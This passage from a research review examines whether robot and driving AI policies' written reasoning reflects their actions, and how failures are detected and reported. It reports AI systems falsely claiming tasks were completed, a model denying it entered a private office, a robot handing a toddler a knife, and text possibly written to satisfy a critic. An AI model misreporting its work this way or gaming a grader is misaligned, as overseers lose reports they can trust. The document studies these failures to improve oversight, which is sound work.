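The strictest definition from Foutter and colleagues lets the image influence the movement only through the text. They also state this requirement as an intervention, in which someone overwrites step $k$ of the chain with different text, $z_k'$. With $o$, $z$ and $a$ again standing for the image, the steps and the movement, the policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

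$$p_\pi\big(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid z_k')}\big[p_\pi(a\mid z_K)\big].$$

The left side gives the probability of each movement after the replacement. The right side gives those probabilities if the policy writes the remaining steps from the new text and then moves according to the last step alone. Replacing a step may therefore change the movement only through the steps that follow it.

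Testing this requires rewriting chains and comparing the resulting movements, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training objective. They use a weaker test that needs only finished chains. Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision such as "yield" or "lane keeping", then outputs 24 positions for the car over the next six seconds. The test consists of five checks:

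- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path fits the justification.

If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when a pair agrees and 0 when it does not, the chain's score is the product over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of five pairs,

$$\mathcal{F}=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v),$$

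so a single failure reduces it to zero.

In the fallen-tree example, the model writes that a tree is in the way and the next lane is clear, justifies going round the tree, and decides to change lanes to the left. The path it outputs also moves left, and all five checks pass. But the network may have computed the path from something else in the image, such as another car moving left, and might have output the same path whatever the text contained.

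The decisive test of whether the path depends on the written decision is to leave the tree in the image, change the decision to "lane keeping", and see whether the path still moves left. Removing the tree would not be enough, because a network that reacts to the tree but ignores the text would also keep the vehicle in its lane.

Passing the checks is probably not necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, although Foutter and colleagues argue that it is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the model mistakes a shadow for a tree, writes that a tree blocks the lane, and changes lane because of what it wrote. The chain accurately explains the decision, and an engineer could learn from it what to repair, but it fails the first check because there is no tree. The score therefore combines accuracy about the road with accuracy about the decision, and a supervisor investigating a mistake mainly needs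 accuracy about the decision.

### Training against a critic

To use the checks in training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates how likely a pair is to agree. They trained it on examples from a set of 40,000 chains. Half were ordinary, from annotated human driving and from the driving model itself. The other half contained deliberate faults, such as a justification taken from another scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all the chains. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

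The critic's estimates then became part of the reward in reinforcement learning:

$$r=-\mathrm{ADE}+\sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e+r_{\text{format}}.$$

ADE is the average displacement error, $P_e$ is the critic's probability that check $e$ passes, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards a correctly formatted answer. The middle term is about −0.5 if all five probabilities are 0.9, but about −5.0 if one of them falls to 0.01, so the model gains little from writing four good links and one contradiction.

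Foutter and colleagues trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with two other rewards, one for path accuracy alone and one for reasoning that resembles a reference answer. The table shows the pass rate for each check, as graded by Gemini.

| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Path accuracy | Resemblance to reference | Pinocchio |
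|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene matches image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows from scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision follows from justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out decision | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues summarise this as improvements in faithfulness of 4 and 18 percentage points over the two other rewards. However, the paths were about 4% less accurate than with the path reward alone. Pinocchio helped most with the two checks that involve the path. It did worse than the resemblance reward on the two that involve the scene, where the critic is also least accurate.

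### Truthful reasoning or a satisfied critic?

Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also scored the results, so some of the improvement may be agreement with Gemini's biases. Under Gemini's instructions, a vague justification that makes no specific claim about the movement also counts as consistent with the path. A model could therefore raise its score by writing "proceed with care" where it used to write "brake to a stop", and this would appear in the table as greater faithfulness.

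The path-accuracy column is another reason for caution. That reward did not depend on the text, yet the share of chains that passed all five checks rose by almost 16 points. Most of the gain came from paths that fitted the text better, which can happen even if the text influences the path no more than before.

Two other rewards in the study were closer to the definition of mechanistic faithfulness. One favoured text that made the model's own path more probable. The other favoured text that raised this probability more than text borrowed from a scene with a different decision did. Only 25.0% and 43.9% of the resulting chains passed all five checks, so these rewards achieved little or nothing by that measure. But the checks could not detect whether the path had come to depend more on the text. Foutter and colleagues could have measured this directly by overwriting steps in the trained models'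 chains, but they did not.

Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes shown to the models, and then judged whether each model's text and path responded to it. In one scene, the model trained for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but output a path that sped up, while the model trained with Pinocchio wrote about the cyclist and braked. The Pinocchio model's text and path both responded appropriately and consistently in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for the larger Alpamayo 1.5. The claim that training for faithfulness makes a model 1.6 times as responsive comes from this comparison. One fewer scene for the Pinocchio model would have cut the ratio to about 1.3.

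When text and path were scored separately, the Pinocchio model's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text properly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car therefore reacted well to a hazard that the text had missed or described poorly. Information about the hazard probably reached the path directly from the image, even though the model had been trained to make its reasoning faithful.

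The evidence suggests that training against the critic produces text that better predicts what the car will do next, which is useful to a passenger or a remote operator. Such training has not been shown to make the text more accurate about why the car acts as it does.

### Choosing the movement that matches the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the written reasoning unchanged and select a movement that matches it. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ so that, before moving, it writes a plan, the steps already completed and the next step. When they trained and tested it on the same ten long LIBERO tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

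Their method uses the fact that the same policy produces different movements from different starting noise. At each new step of the plan, it works as follows:

1. The policy generates ten candidate sequences of movements.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play them out until the policy would next stop to write.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compares images of each outcome with the written step.
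4. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

Wu, Li and colleagues compared this with the same policy acting on its first attempt, with 50 runs per task.

| Test | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Objects replaced or added | 91% | 98% |
| New viewpoint and background | 25% | 45% |
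| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

The method can only choose among movements that the policy already produces. With the smallest training set, success on new combinations fell from 18% to 16%, presumably because the policy rarely generated a suitable candidate.

Average computing time per control step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. The robot can wait much longer than that before starting a step of its plan. Each query to GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds, and although the queries run in the background, the robot cannot begin the step until one candidate has passed. An arm in a factory might therefore stand still for several seconds before each pick.

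All of these results also come from simulation, where the predictor is a copy of the robot's world, so its predictions are almost perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either would let bad movements through.

Matching gives the text a real influence on which movement the software selects. If someone changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", the software would reject candidates that ended with the soup in the gripper. But this influence comes from the selection procedure and covers only the outcome. The procedure doesn't explain why a candidate closed its gripper early, and a wrong plan would make the software select the wrong movement. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, which a supervisor would want it to judge correctly when the gripper closes just short of a bowl.

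### Text that the movement never uses

Generating text slows a robot down even without matching. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) found that it took 53% to 70% of the computing time for each action chunk in the reasoning policies they trained on LIBERO and on driving. They asked whether a robot has to generate the text in order to move, or whether learning to write it is enough.

To find out, they trained three versions of the same policy. The first was trained without reasoning text. The second wrote reasoning text and used it to generate the movement. The third, TacitVLA, learned from the same text, but a mask prevented its action expert from using it. With $a$ for the action, $c$ for the images, instruction and other context, and $r$ for the text, the second version computes $\pi(a\mid c,r)$ and TacitVLA computes $\pi(a\mid c)$.

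| Test | No reasoning text | Movement uses text | Movement cannot use text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| RMBench memory tasks | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving (scene score) | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

TacitVLA performed as well as the version that used the text. On LIBERO, it produced each set of movements in 147 milliseconds, while the other version took 495. The robot carries out each set in 250 milliseconds, so only TacitVLA could keep up. Lu and colleagues point out that a policy writes its text from the same context that the action expert already receives, so the text gives the action expert extra computation but no new information. This fits the earlier finding that DeepThinkVLA performed almost as well when Yin and colleagues hid its chain. The version that used the text may still have relied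 on it, because a policy can rely on a source it doesn't need.

TacitVLA can still write its reasoning while the robot moves, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this could help people interpret it in safety-critical settings, but they leave that use to future work. The text might often pass all five of Foutter and colleagues' checks, because the network produces the text and the movement from the same internal states. But rewriting the text could not change the current movement. The fallen-tree problem is therefore part of the design, and a supervisor reading the screen could not tell that the text had no effect on the movement.

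On tasks that require memory, the text does affect the robot's movements, because the policy adds each subtask it writes to a running list and later movements depend on that list. In one task the robot has to count button presses, and only the list records how many it has made. TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% of runs, compared with 7.7% for the version with no list and no training on reasoning text. The list gives a supervisor a record that the robot also uses, though it shows what the robot attempted and not why.

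### Reasoning in images and internal states

Some models generate pictures of a subgoal instead of text. A person can check a picture quickly, but producing one is slow. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) reports that, in tests on general vision-language models, methods that generate or process images while reasoning took 76% to 277% longer than the base model. Methods that reason in internal states, using lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, took only 2% to 8% longer. Like text, the pictures may also be unnecessary. Lu and colleagues cite Fast-WAM, a model trained to predict future video, which remained competitive when it skipped the prediction at run time.

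Several robot models of 2026 therefore reason internally rather than in writing. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares internal reasoning, written reasoning and no reasoning under a limit of about 144 milliseconds per decision. Internal reasoning succeeded in 98.3% of runs, no reasoning in 91.2% and written reasoning in 78.8%. Written reasoning did worse than none because the limit cut it short, so the comparison shows the harm done by interrupting it more than any weakness it has when complete.

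*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces about 250 tokens of text with six internal vectors. This cuts computing time by up to 89.3% compared with an earlier model that writes its reasoning. The earlier model is more than twice as large, but Fast-ThinkAct is still seven times as fast as a version of that model close to its own size. It also succeeded slightly more often on simulated two-armed tasks, in 65.7% of runs against 62.4% in the easier setting.

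It also comes with a translator. A small language model, the verbaliser, turns the six vectors $\mathbf{z}$ back into text. For training, a teacher model writes several reasoning texts, and the developers keep the best, $\tau^+$, and the worst, $\tau^-$, as measured by reward. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^+\mid\mathbf{z})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^-\mid\mathbf{z})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right)\right],$$

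where $p_\psi$ is the verbaliser's probability for a text when it has the vectors, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability without them, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the vectors favour the better text over the worse one. The vectors must therefore carry some information about good reasoning, and the verbaliser cannot simply write the same fluent text every time.

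But the target is what the teacher wrote, not a record of how the smaller model reached its decision. The last stage of training keeps the verbaliser fixed and adjusts the model's vectors until they translate into good text, which raises the same doubt as training against a critic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", but say this does not affect the robot's actions because the action model never uses the text. An inaccurate description can still mislead a person who relies on it.

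Fast-ThinkAct also outputs five points of a planned path, which may be more trustworthy than its written reasoning. The points come from the same internal states that guide the action model, and software can draw them on the camera image. The drawn path is closer to what the action model receives than a translated sentence is. An operator could see from it that the arm is heading for the wrong bowl, but not why.

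Internal states can also contain too little information to translate. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) warns that without explicit supervision its model's internal vectors may become nearly identical, especially when there are many of them. It therefore limits the model to one vector per reasoning step.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) train a policy that computes up to two "thought" vectors before generating movements and never translates them into words. They argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers too many movements to determine the next one. During training, a second copy of the policy, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, must also predict the correct movements from the thought vectors. On LIBERO-PRO, the policy averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Most of the gain came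 from moved objects (26.8% to 39.3%) and changed tasks (24.8% to 37.1%), where repeating a memorised movement fails.

These unreadable thoughts may influence the movement more than many written chains do. Wu, Matsushima and Ota designed the policy so that its movements have to draw on the thoughts, and when they removed the thoughts, the policy succeeded less often with moved objects and changed tasks. To inspect the thoughts, they plot them as points in two dimensions. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The plotted points began near those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those from runs with the socks on the right. An engineer could take this as a sign that the policy had detected the change, but only because the team had recorded runs of both kinds for comparison. For a situation nobody has recorded, the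 plot has no labelled region to compare with.

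## Does the robot tell the truth about what it did?

A robot's model generates its reasoning chain before the robot moves, but a remote operator who finds a stopped arm, or an investigator who arrives the next day, depends on a report produced afterwards. That report is often just the word "done". It can be false because the model misinterpreted what happened, or because it interpreted the events correctly but reported something else.

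Suppose the gripper misses the bowl, but the robot reports that the bowl is on the plate. A better camera or a second look might prevent this error if the model misread the last camera image, but not if the model had already written that the gripper was empty. The report is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs separate evidence of what the model had inferred before it answered.

### A denial and a knife

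*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as text hypotheticals and with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

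Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bringing the knife is mainly a safety failure, but it also matters for reporting, because a model that doesn't understand what it handed over, or to whom, cannot report it correctly afterwards, even if it is honest.

The denials are misreports, but "knew or suspected" covers two cases. If the model had concluded that it entered the office, its denial contradicted that conclusion. If it only suspected this, the denial hid its doubt, and an honest answer would have been "I may have". The figure of 62 includes both cases, so it does not show how often the model denied something it had firmly concluded.

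Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to provoke failures and warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates, so a household can't use the 62 to estimate how often its own robot would deny something. The contrast with the text answers is also hard to interpret, because a written scenario can state facts that the robot's model has to work out from what it sees. The model may behave worse with the robot because it misreads the scene, because it is less honest, or both.

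*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) controls for part of this. Alt tested six models on eleven tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as clearing away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question to control of a simulated arm, and always included the information that reveals the hazard. The share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% on the arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase, while the three closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable change. The closed models' result is compatible with Bhamidipaty and colleagues' view that Claude has trouble understanding its surroundings, though the two studies used different scenarios and different versions of the model.

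Alt's study also shows one way to find out whether a model had identified a hazard before it acted. A second language model reads what the first one wrote before acting, including its reasoning where available, and records whether it flagged the hazard. The models had flagged it in 73% of unsafe episodes: 90% when the model gave a single answer and 55% when it acted step by step, partly because the step-by-step episodes gave the second model less text to read. A written warning is good evidence that the model had identified the hazard, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a network can act on information that it never writes down.

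In one of Alt's tasks, the robot has just knocked over a bacterial culture, and a colleague asks it to put away a tube standing in the spill. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone. On the simulated arm, four of the six models moved the tube in 39 of 40 episodes, and the other two had refused the earlier step that causes the spill. The 39 episodes include some in which the model first declined and then gave way to the operator, so some models may have reported the spill before moving the tube.

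### When "done" is false

Most reports a supervisor reads are routine claims that a task is finished. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operated robots through software. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. They made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) has agents end each attempt by declaring success or failure, and compares the declaration with a verifier's verdict, which the agent cannot see. The table shows one system that uses OpenAI's Astra and two that use Anthropic's Claude Opus. The last column shows the remaining attempts, which ended without a declaration, for instance because the agent had reached its budget limit.

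| System | Successes reported as success | Failures reported as failure | Failures reported as success | Failures with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 98.2% | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Opus, reference version | 97.3% | 36.8% | 34.2% | 29.0% |
| Opus, in Claude Code | 88.2% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 43.9% |

Opus makes fewer false claims in Claude Code than in the reference version, but only because it reports less often. When a failed attempt did end in a report, the report was false about 48% of the time for both Opus systems and 18% of the time for Astra.

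A supervisor needs to know how likely it is that a robot has succeeded when it reports success. If $s$ is the robot's success rate, $c$ the share of successes that it reports as success, and $f$ the share of failures that it reports as success, then

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{s\,c}{s\,c+(1-s)\,f}.$$

For the reference version of Opus, $c$ is 0.973 and $f$ is 0.342. If the robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts, a claim of success is correct 96% of the time. If it succeeds in only 30% and reports in the same way, the claim is correct 55% of the time. For Astra, the figures are 98% and 74%. So a claim of success is much less reliable on tasks the robot often fails.

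A model may also falsely report "done" without holding any belief about the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that models reported success when they had made no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. Some models also failed to report real successes. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes.

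When an agent gives its reasons, the mistake can be easier to locate. In one example from *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), an agent that had to wash its face and then eat bread ate an eggplant instead of the bread. It recorded progress with 96% confidence and wrote, "I infer bread was consumed." In another example, the agent concluded with 88% confidence that it had finished eating because its hand was empty, although the uneaten bread was still in view. These examples don't show how common such errors are, but they show that a supervisor can't rely on high confidence to identify correct reports.

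Telling the agent which of its actions failed makes it only slightly less likely to claim success falsely. In *RUIBench*, the agent ended 87.5% of failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and this feedback reduced that share to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but the robot did not complete more tasks. A task can fail even when each action succeeds. For example, a gripper can close as commanded without grasping anything.

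### Reconstructing a failure from sensor records

A separate system can also produce the account, using what the robot's sensors recorded. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built an early system of this kind with a large language model. It works from colour and depth images, sound, the state of the gripper and the robot's written plan:

1. Software identifies the objects in each image and places them in three dimensions. Simple rules then determine relations such as "inside" or "on top of", and an image-recognition model labels states such as an open fridge door.
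2. The system cuts the sound recording into clips and gives each one a label from a fixed list.
3. It keeps the moments when the scene changes, a sound starts or ends, or the robot finishes a step of its plan, and describes each in a line of text.
4. The language model, GPT-4, reads the description at the end of each step and decides whether the step succeeded. When it finds a failure, it reads the earlier descriptions and states a cause. If every step succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

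To label a sound clip $s$, the system converts the clip and every candidate label $l$ into vectors, $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(l)$, and chooses the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l}\frac{f_1(s)\cdot f_2(l)}{\lVert f_1(s)\rVert\,\lVert f_2(l)\rVert}.$$

The formula always selects a label, so an unexpected noise gets the name of whichever listed sound it most resembles.

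In one example, the robot tried to put a pot on the stove 44 seconds into the task, but it was not holding the pot. The system traced the failure to the 36th second, when the robot had dropped the pot on the way. The last image alone could have shown that the pot was missing, but not when the robot dropped it.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 failures they created in simulation. Human evaluators judged whether each stated cause was correct and informative, and the researchers compared the stated time of each failure with the actual time. The table shows results for the full system and three reduced versions. Execution failures happen while the robot carries out a step, and planning failures come from a mistake in the plan.

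| Version | Execution: cause | Execution: time | Planning: cause | Planning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 96.0% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Only the descriptions from the end of each step | 76.7% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Language model summarises the records itself | 55.8% | 67.4% | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| No step-by-step check | 46.5% | 62.8% | 61.4% | 70.2% |

The same language model did much better when it first located the failed step and then looked for the cause. A planner that received its explanations corrected 79.1% of execution failures, compared with 41.9% without them.

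These scores come from unusually good records, because the simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object. Liu and colleagues also collected 30 failures on a real arm controlled by a person, and accuracy on these was slightly lower because the software made perception errors. Removing the sound reduced accuracy on execution failures by about 20%, since a camera can miss a falling object or a burner hidden under a pot. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) compared REFLECT with a newer system that narrates a robot's experience, but had to run REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone.

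Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model to explain failures directly from images. They took successful simulated demonstrations of 79 tasks and spoiled them in seven ways:

- The gripper doesn't close on the object.
- The object slips from the gripper.
- The gripper moves to a position slightly off target.
- It turns to the wrong angle.
- It doesn't turn at all.
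- The robot carries out the steps in the wrong order.
- It handles the wrong object.

This produced about 49,000 training examples with known causes. The model takes a grid of images as input, with camera views in rows and moments in columns. It classifies the step as a success or failure, then generates an explanation if the step failed. It outperformed GPT-4o, which had examples in its prompt, by 10.3% across several measures and datasets, including real-world failures.

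The researchers created each failure themselves, so they could check the explanations against a known cause. But the model learned to explain failures using only the seven categories, and none of them describes a gripper that closes too early. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, the nearest category is a position slightly off target, which fits whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon.

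Later systems still make mistakes about spatial relations. The model in *Guardian* (2025) correctly identified that a robot had moved a pot to the right-hand burner, but missed that the pot was above the burner, not below it. In another example, it failed to detect that an object was upside down. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) gives a vision-language model the narrower task of searching the whole video for the earliest moment of failure. An investigator could use that to find the relevant part of a long recording before asking what caused the failure.

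### Comparing the robot's account with the log

*RUIBench* makes the most direct comparison between a robot's own report and a separate check. When an agent had falsely claimed to have completed a task, a fresh model judged the outcome from only the final images the agent had already received. It caught 70.2% of the false claims by Claude Code and 80.9% of those by Codex, so the agents could have avoided most of their false reports without better sensors. These percentages do not measure how often the judge rejects true claims, which a supervisor would also need to know.

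*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) examines both kinds of error using a separate evaluator on three real robots. The evaluator receives the camera images and a statement of what the scene should look like after each step. The researchers tested it at 90 moments, 30 after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 in the middle of a task. It was right in 93.3% of cases. It recognised every success, but judged 6.7% of the failures and 13.3% of the unfinished tasks to be successful. A separate evaluator can therefore make far fewer mistakes than the agents in *RUIBench*, but like them it errs towards reporting success.

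Both this evaluator and REFLECT need a description of what each step was supposed to achieve. A general-purpose model that commands skills can supply this in its plan. Some VLAs output only movements, which leaves an evaluator with little more than the original instruction. It could still detect that the bowl is not on the plate, but might have trouble identifying which step went wrong.

Sensors do not record a robot's reasons, and the robot may no longer have access to them when someone asks. In Alt's simulator, the models received camera images from only their last three turns, and the software did not pass their earlier reasoning back to them. If someone asked such a model why it had put the knife in the toy box ten turns earlier, it would have to infer a reason, much as an outsider would. An investigator with the saved reasoning would have more evidence about the decision than the robot's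 model, although that reasoning may not reflect what caused the movement.

An investigator therefore needs more than one kind of record. After a denial like Fable 5.1's, a log of the robot's position could show that it had entered the office. Only text the model wrote before the denial, or other evidence of its internal state, could show whether the model knew this. If the operator had saved only the robot's final report, the investigator could not determine either.

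## Can a supervisor be warned of a failure and told its cause?

Unlike a report made after a run, a run-time failure detector can raise an alarm while the robot still has time to stop, back up or ask for help. At every step, the detector computes a score from what has happened so far and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors output only this score, so an operator learns that something is wrong but not the cause, such as the gripper closing too soon or the camera slipping.

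### What a detector can watch

Some detectors use only the robot's planned movements. One, called STAC, measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap in time, since a failing policy tends to change its planned movements erratically. But a robot can also fail while steadily repeating a useless movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress.

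Other detectors measure uncertainty. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each movement value it could choose, and a low probability for the chosen value may signal trouble. With other policies, researchers can generate several action chunks from the same image and measure how much they differ.

A further group uses the policy's activations. In *SAFE* (2025), a small network $g$ takes the final-layer activations $\mathbf{e}_\tau$ at each step, and the detector adds up its outputs:

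$$s_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}\sigma\big(g(\mathbf{e}_\tau)\big).$$

Training the detector requires only a label of success or failure for each run, not the time of the failure. The SAFE researchers had noticed that when $\pi_0$-FAST was failing, for instance after the robot dropped a pot, its activations moved into the same region whatever the task. They therefore expected one detector to work on tasks it had not been trained on.

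The table shows their comparison in simulation. Each number is an AUROC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one.

| What the detector uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely action token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement between successive chunks | 0.74 | 0.74 |
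| Distance of activations from those in earlier runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE's trained network | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Not all rows average over the same policies, because some methods don't apply to every policy. On new tasks with $\pi_0$-FAST, the version of STAC that samples ten actions scored 0.85, slightly above both versions of SAFE. But sampling ten actions more than doubles that policy's computing time, whereas SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

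A separate vision-language model can also judge from recordings whether a robot failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on recordings of 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

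The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where the outcome depended on physical contact. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. A gripper that closes just short of a bowl is hard for them to judge because a grasp and a miss may differ by a few pixels. Cropping the recording to the relevant region raised the best model's score by 2.4 points.

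An outside judge can at least work with any robot. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a detector based on a policy's internal features can pick up a failure before it is visible in the scene, but that engineers have to refit it for each policy.

### Does the robot's confidence match its success?

A robot could also give its supervisor an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. With $C$ for this confidence and $Y=1$ for success, the estimate is calibrated if

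$$P(Y=1\mid C=c)=c.$$

Of all the runs with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should succeed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on LIBERO with four VLAs that output movements as tokens. For OpenVLA, they averaged the probability of the chosen token over the movement's $D$ components, such as sideways motion and gripper position:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k p^{(d)}_{t,k}.$$

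The network learned these probabilities to predict the next movement, so they may not match the chance of completing the task. Before the first movement, OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on task suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern.

The reliability of OpenVLA's confidence also varied during a run, improving until about halfway through and then levelling off or deteriorating. After the arm knocks over a wine bottle and can no longer complete the task, the model may still assign a high probability to its next movement, which would mislead a supervisor about whether the task can succeed.

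Zollo and Zemel reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40% by averaging its confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. They also proposed rescaling the confidence for each component of an action separately, because a policy may be overconfident about wrist rotation and underconfident about the gripper. They tested only in simulation and did not cover policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ that generate movements with an action expert.

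To warn a supervisor of failure, a robot's confidence must be well calibrated and must also differ between runs that succeed and runs that fail, a property Lee and See call resolution. In SAFE's comparison, OpenVLA's token probabilities separated successful from failed runs little better than chance.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A low threshold catches more failures but interrupts more good runs. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recordings of successes. Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and uses the highest of these 19 values as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 scores, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

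*VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold like this one because its runs vary greatly in length. SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026) let the threshold $\delta_t$ change during the run, since a score that is normal near the end may be alarming near the start. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$P(s_t\le\delta_t\ \text{for all }t\mid\text{success})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that gave every run nearly the same score could meet it and still miss almost every failure.

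The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new run could have been any one of the recorded runs. A moved camera or an unfamiliar object breaks this assumption, and a new task can too. SAFE set its thresholds on familiar tasks before testing on new ones. Its results on the new tasks are evidence that the detector works, but the formula does not guarantee the false-alarm rate there.

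In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With $\pi_0$, SAFE scored 0.41 on average over nine settings of $\alpha$. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised SAFE's score to 0.54. With $\pi_0$-FAST, the same change raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for calling every run a failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes in conditions.

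A detector can also keep learning at the site. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this by replaying 434 recorded runs of a real robot arm. After a switch of task or policy version, the updated detector ranked failures better than a fixed one. Before any switch, it ranked them worse, scoring 0.56 against the fixed detector's 0.62. It also needs someone to label the outcome of every run.

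### Why most alarms can be false

SAFE describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$. The guarantee concerns the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so setting $\alpha$ to 5% does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct, though an operator might read it that way. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails, as does the share of a robot's claims of success that are correct.

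Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Successful runs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 alarms are real, or 43%.

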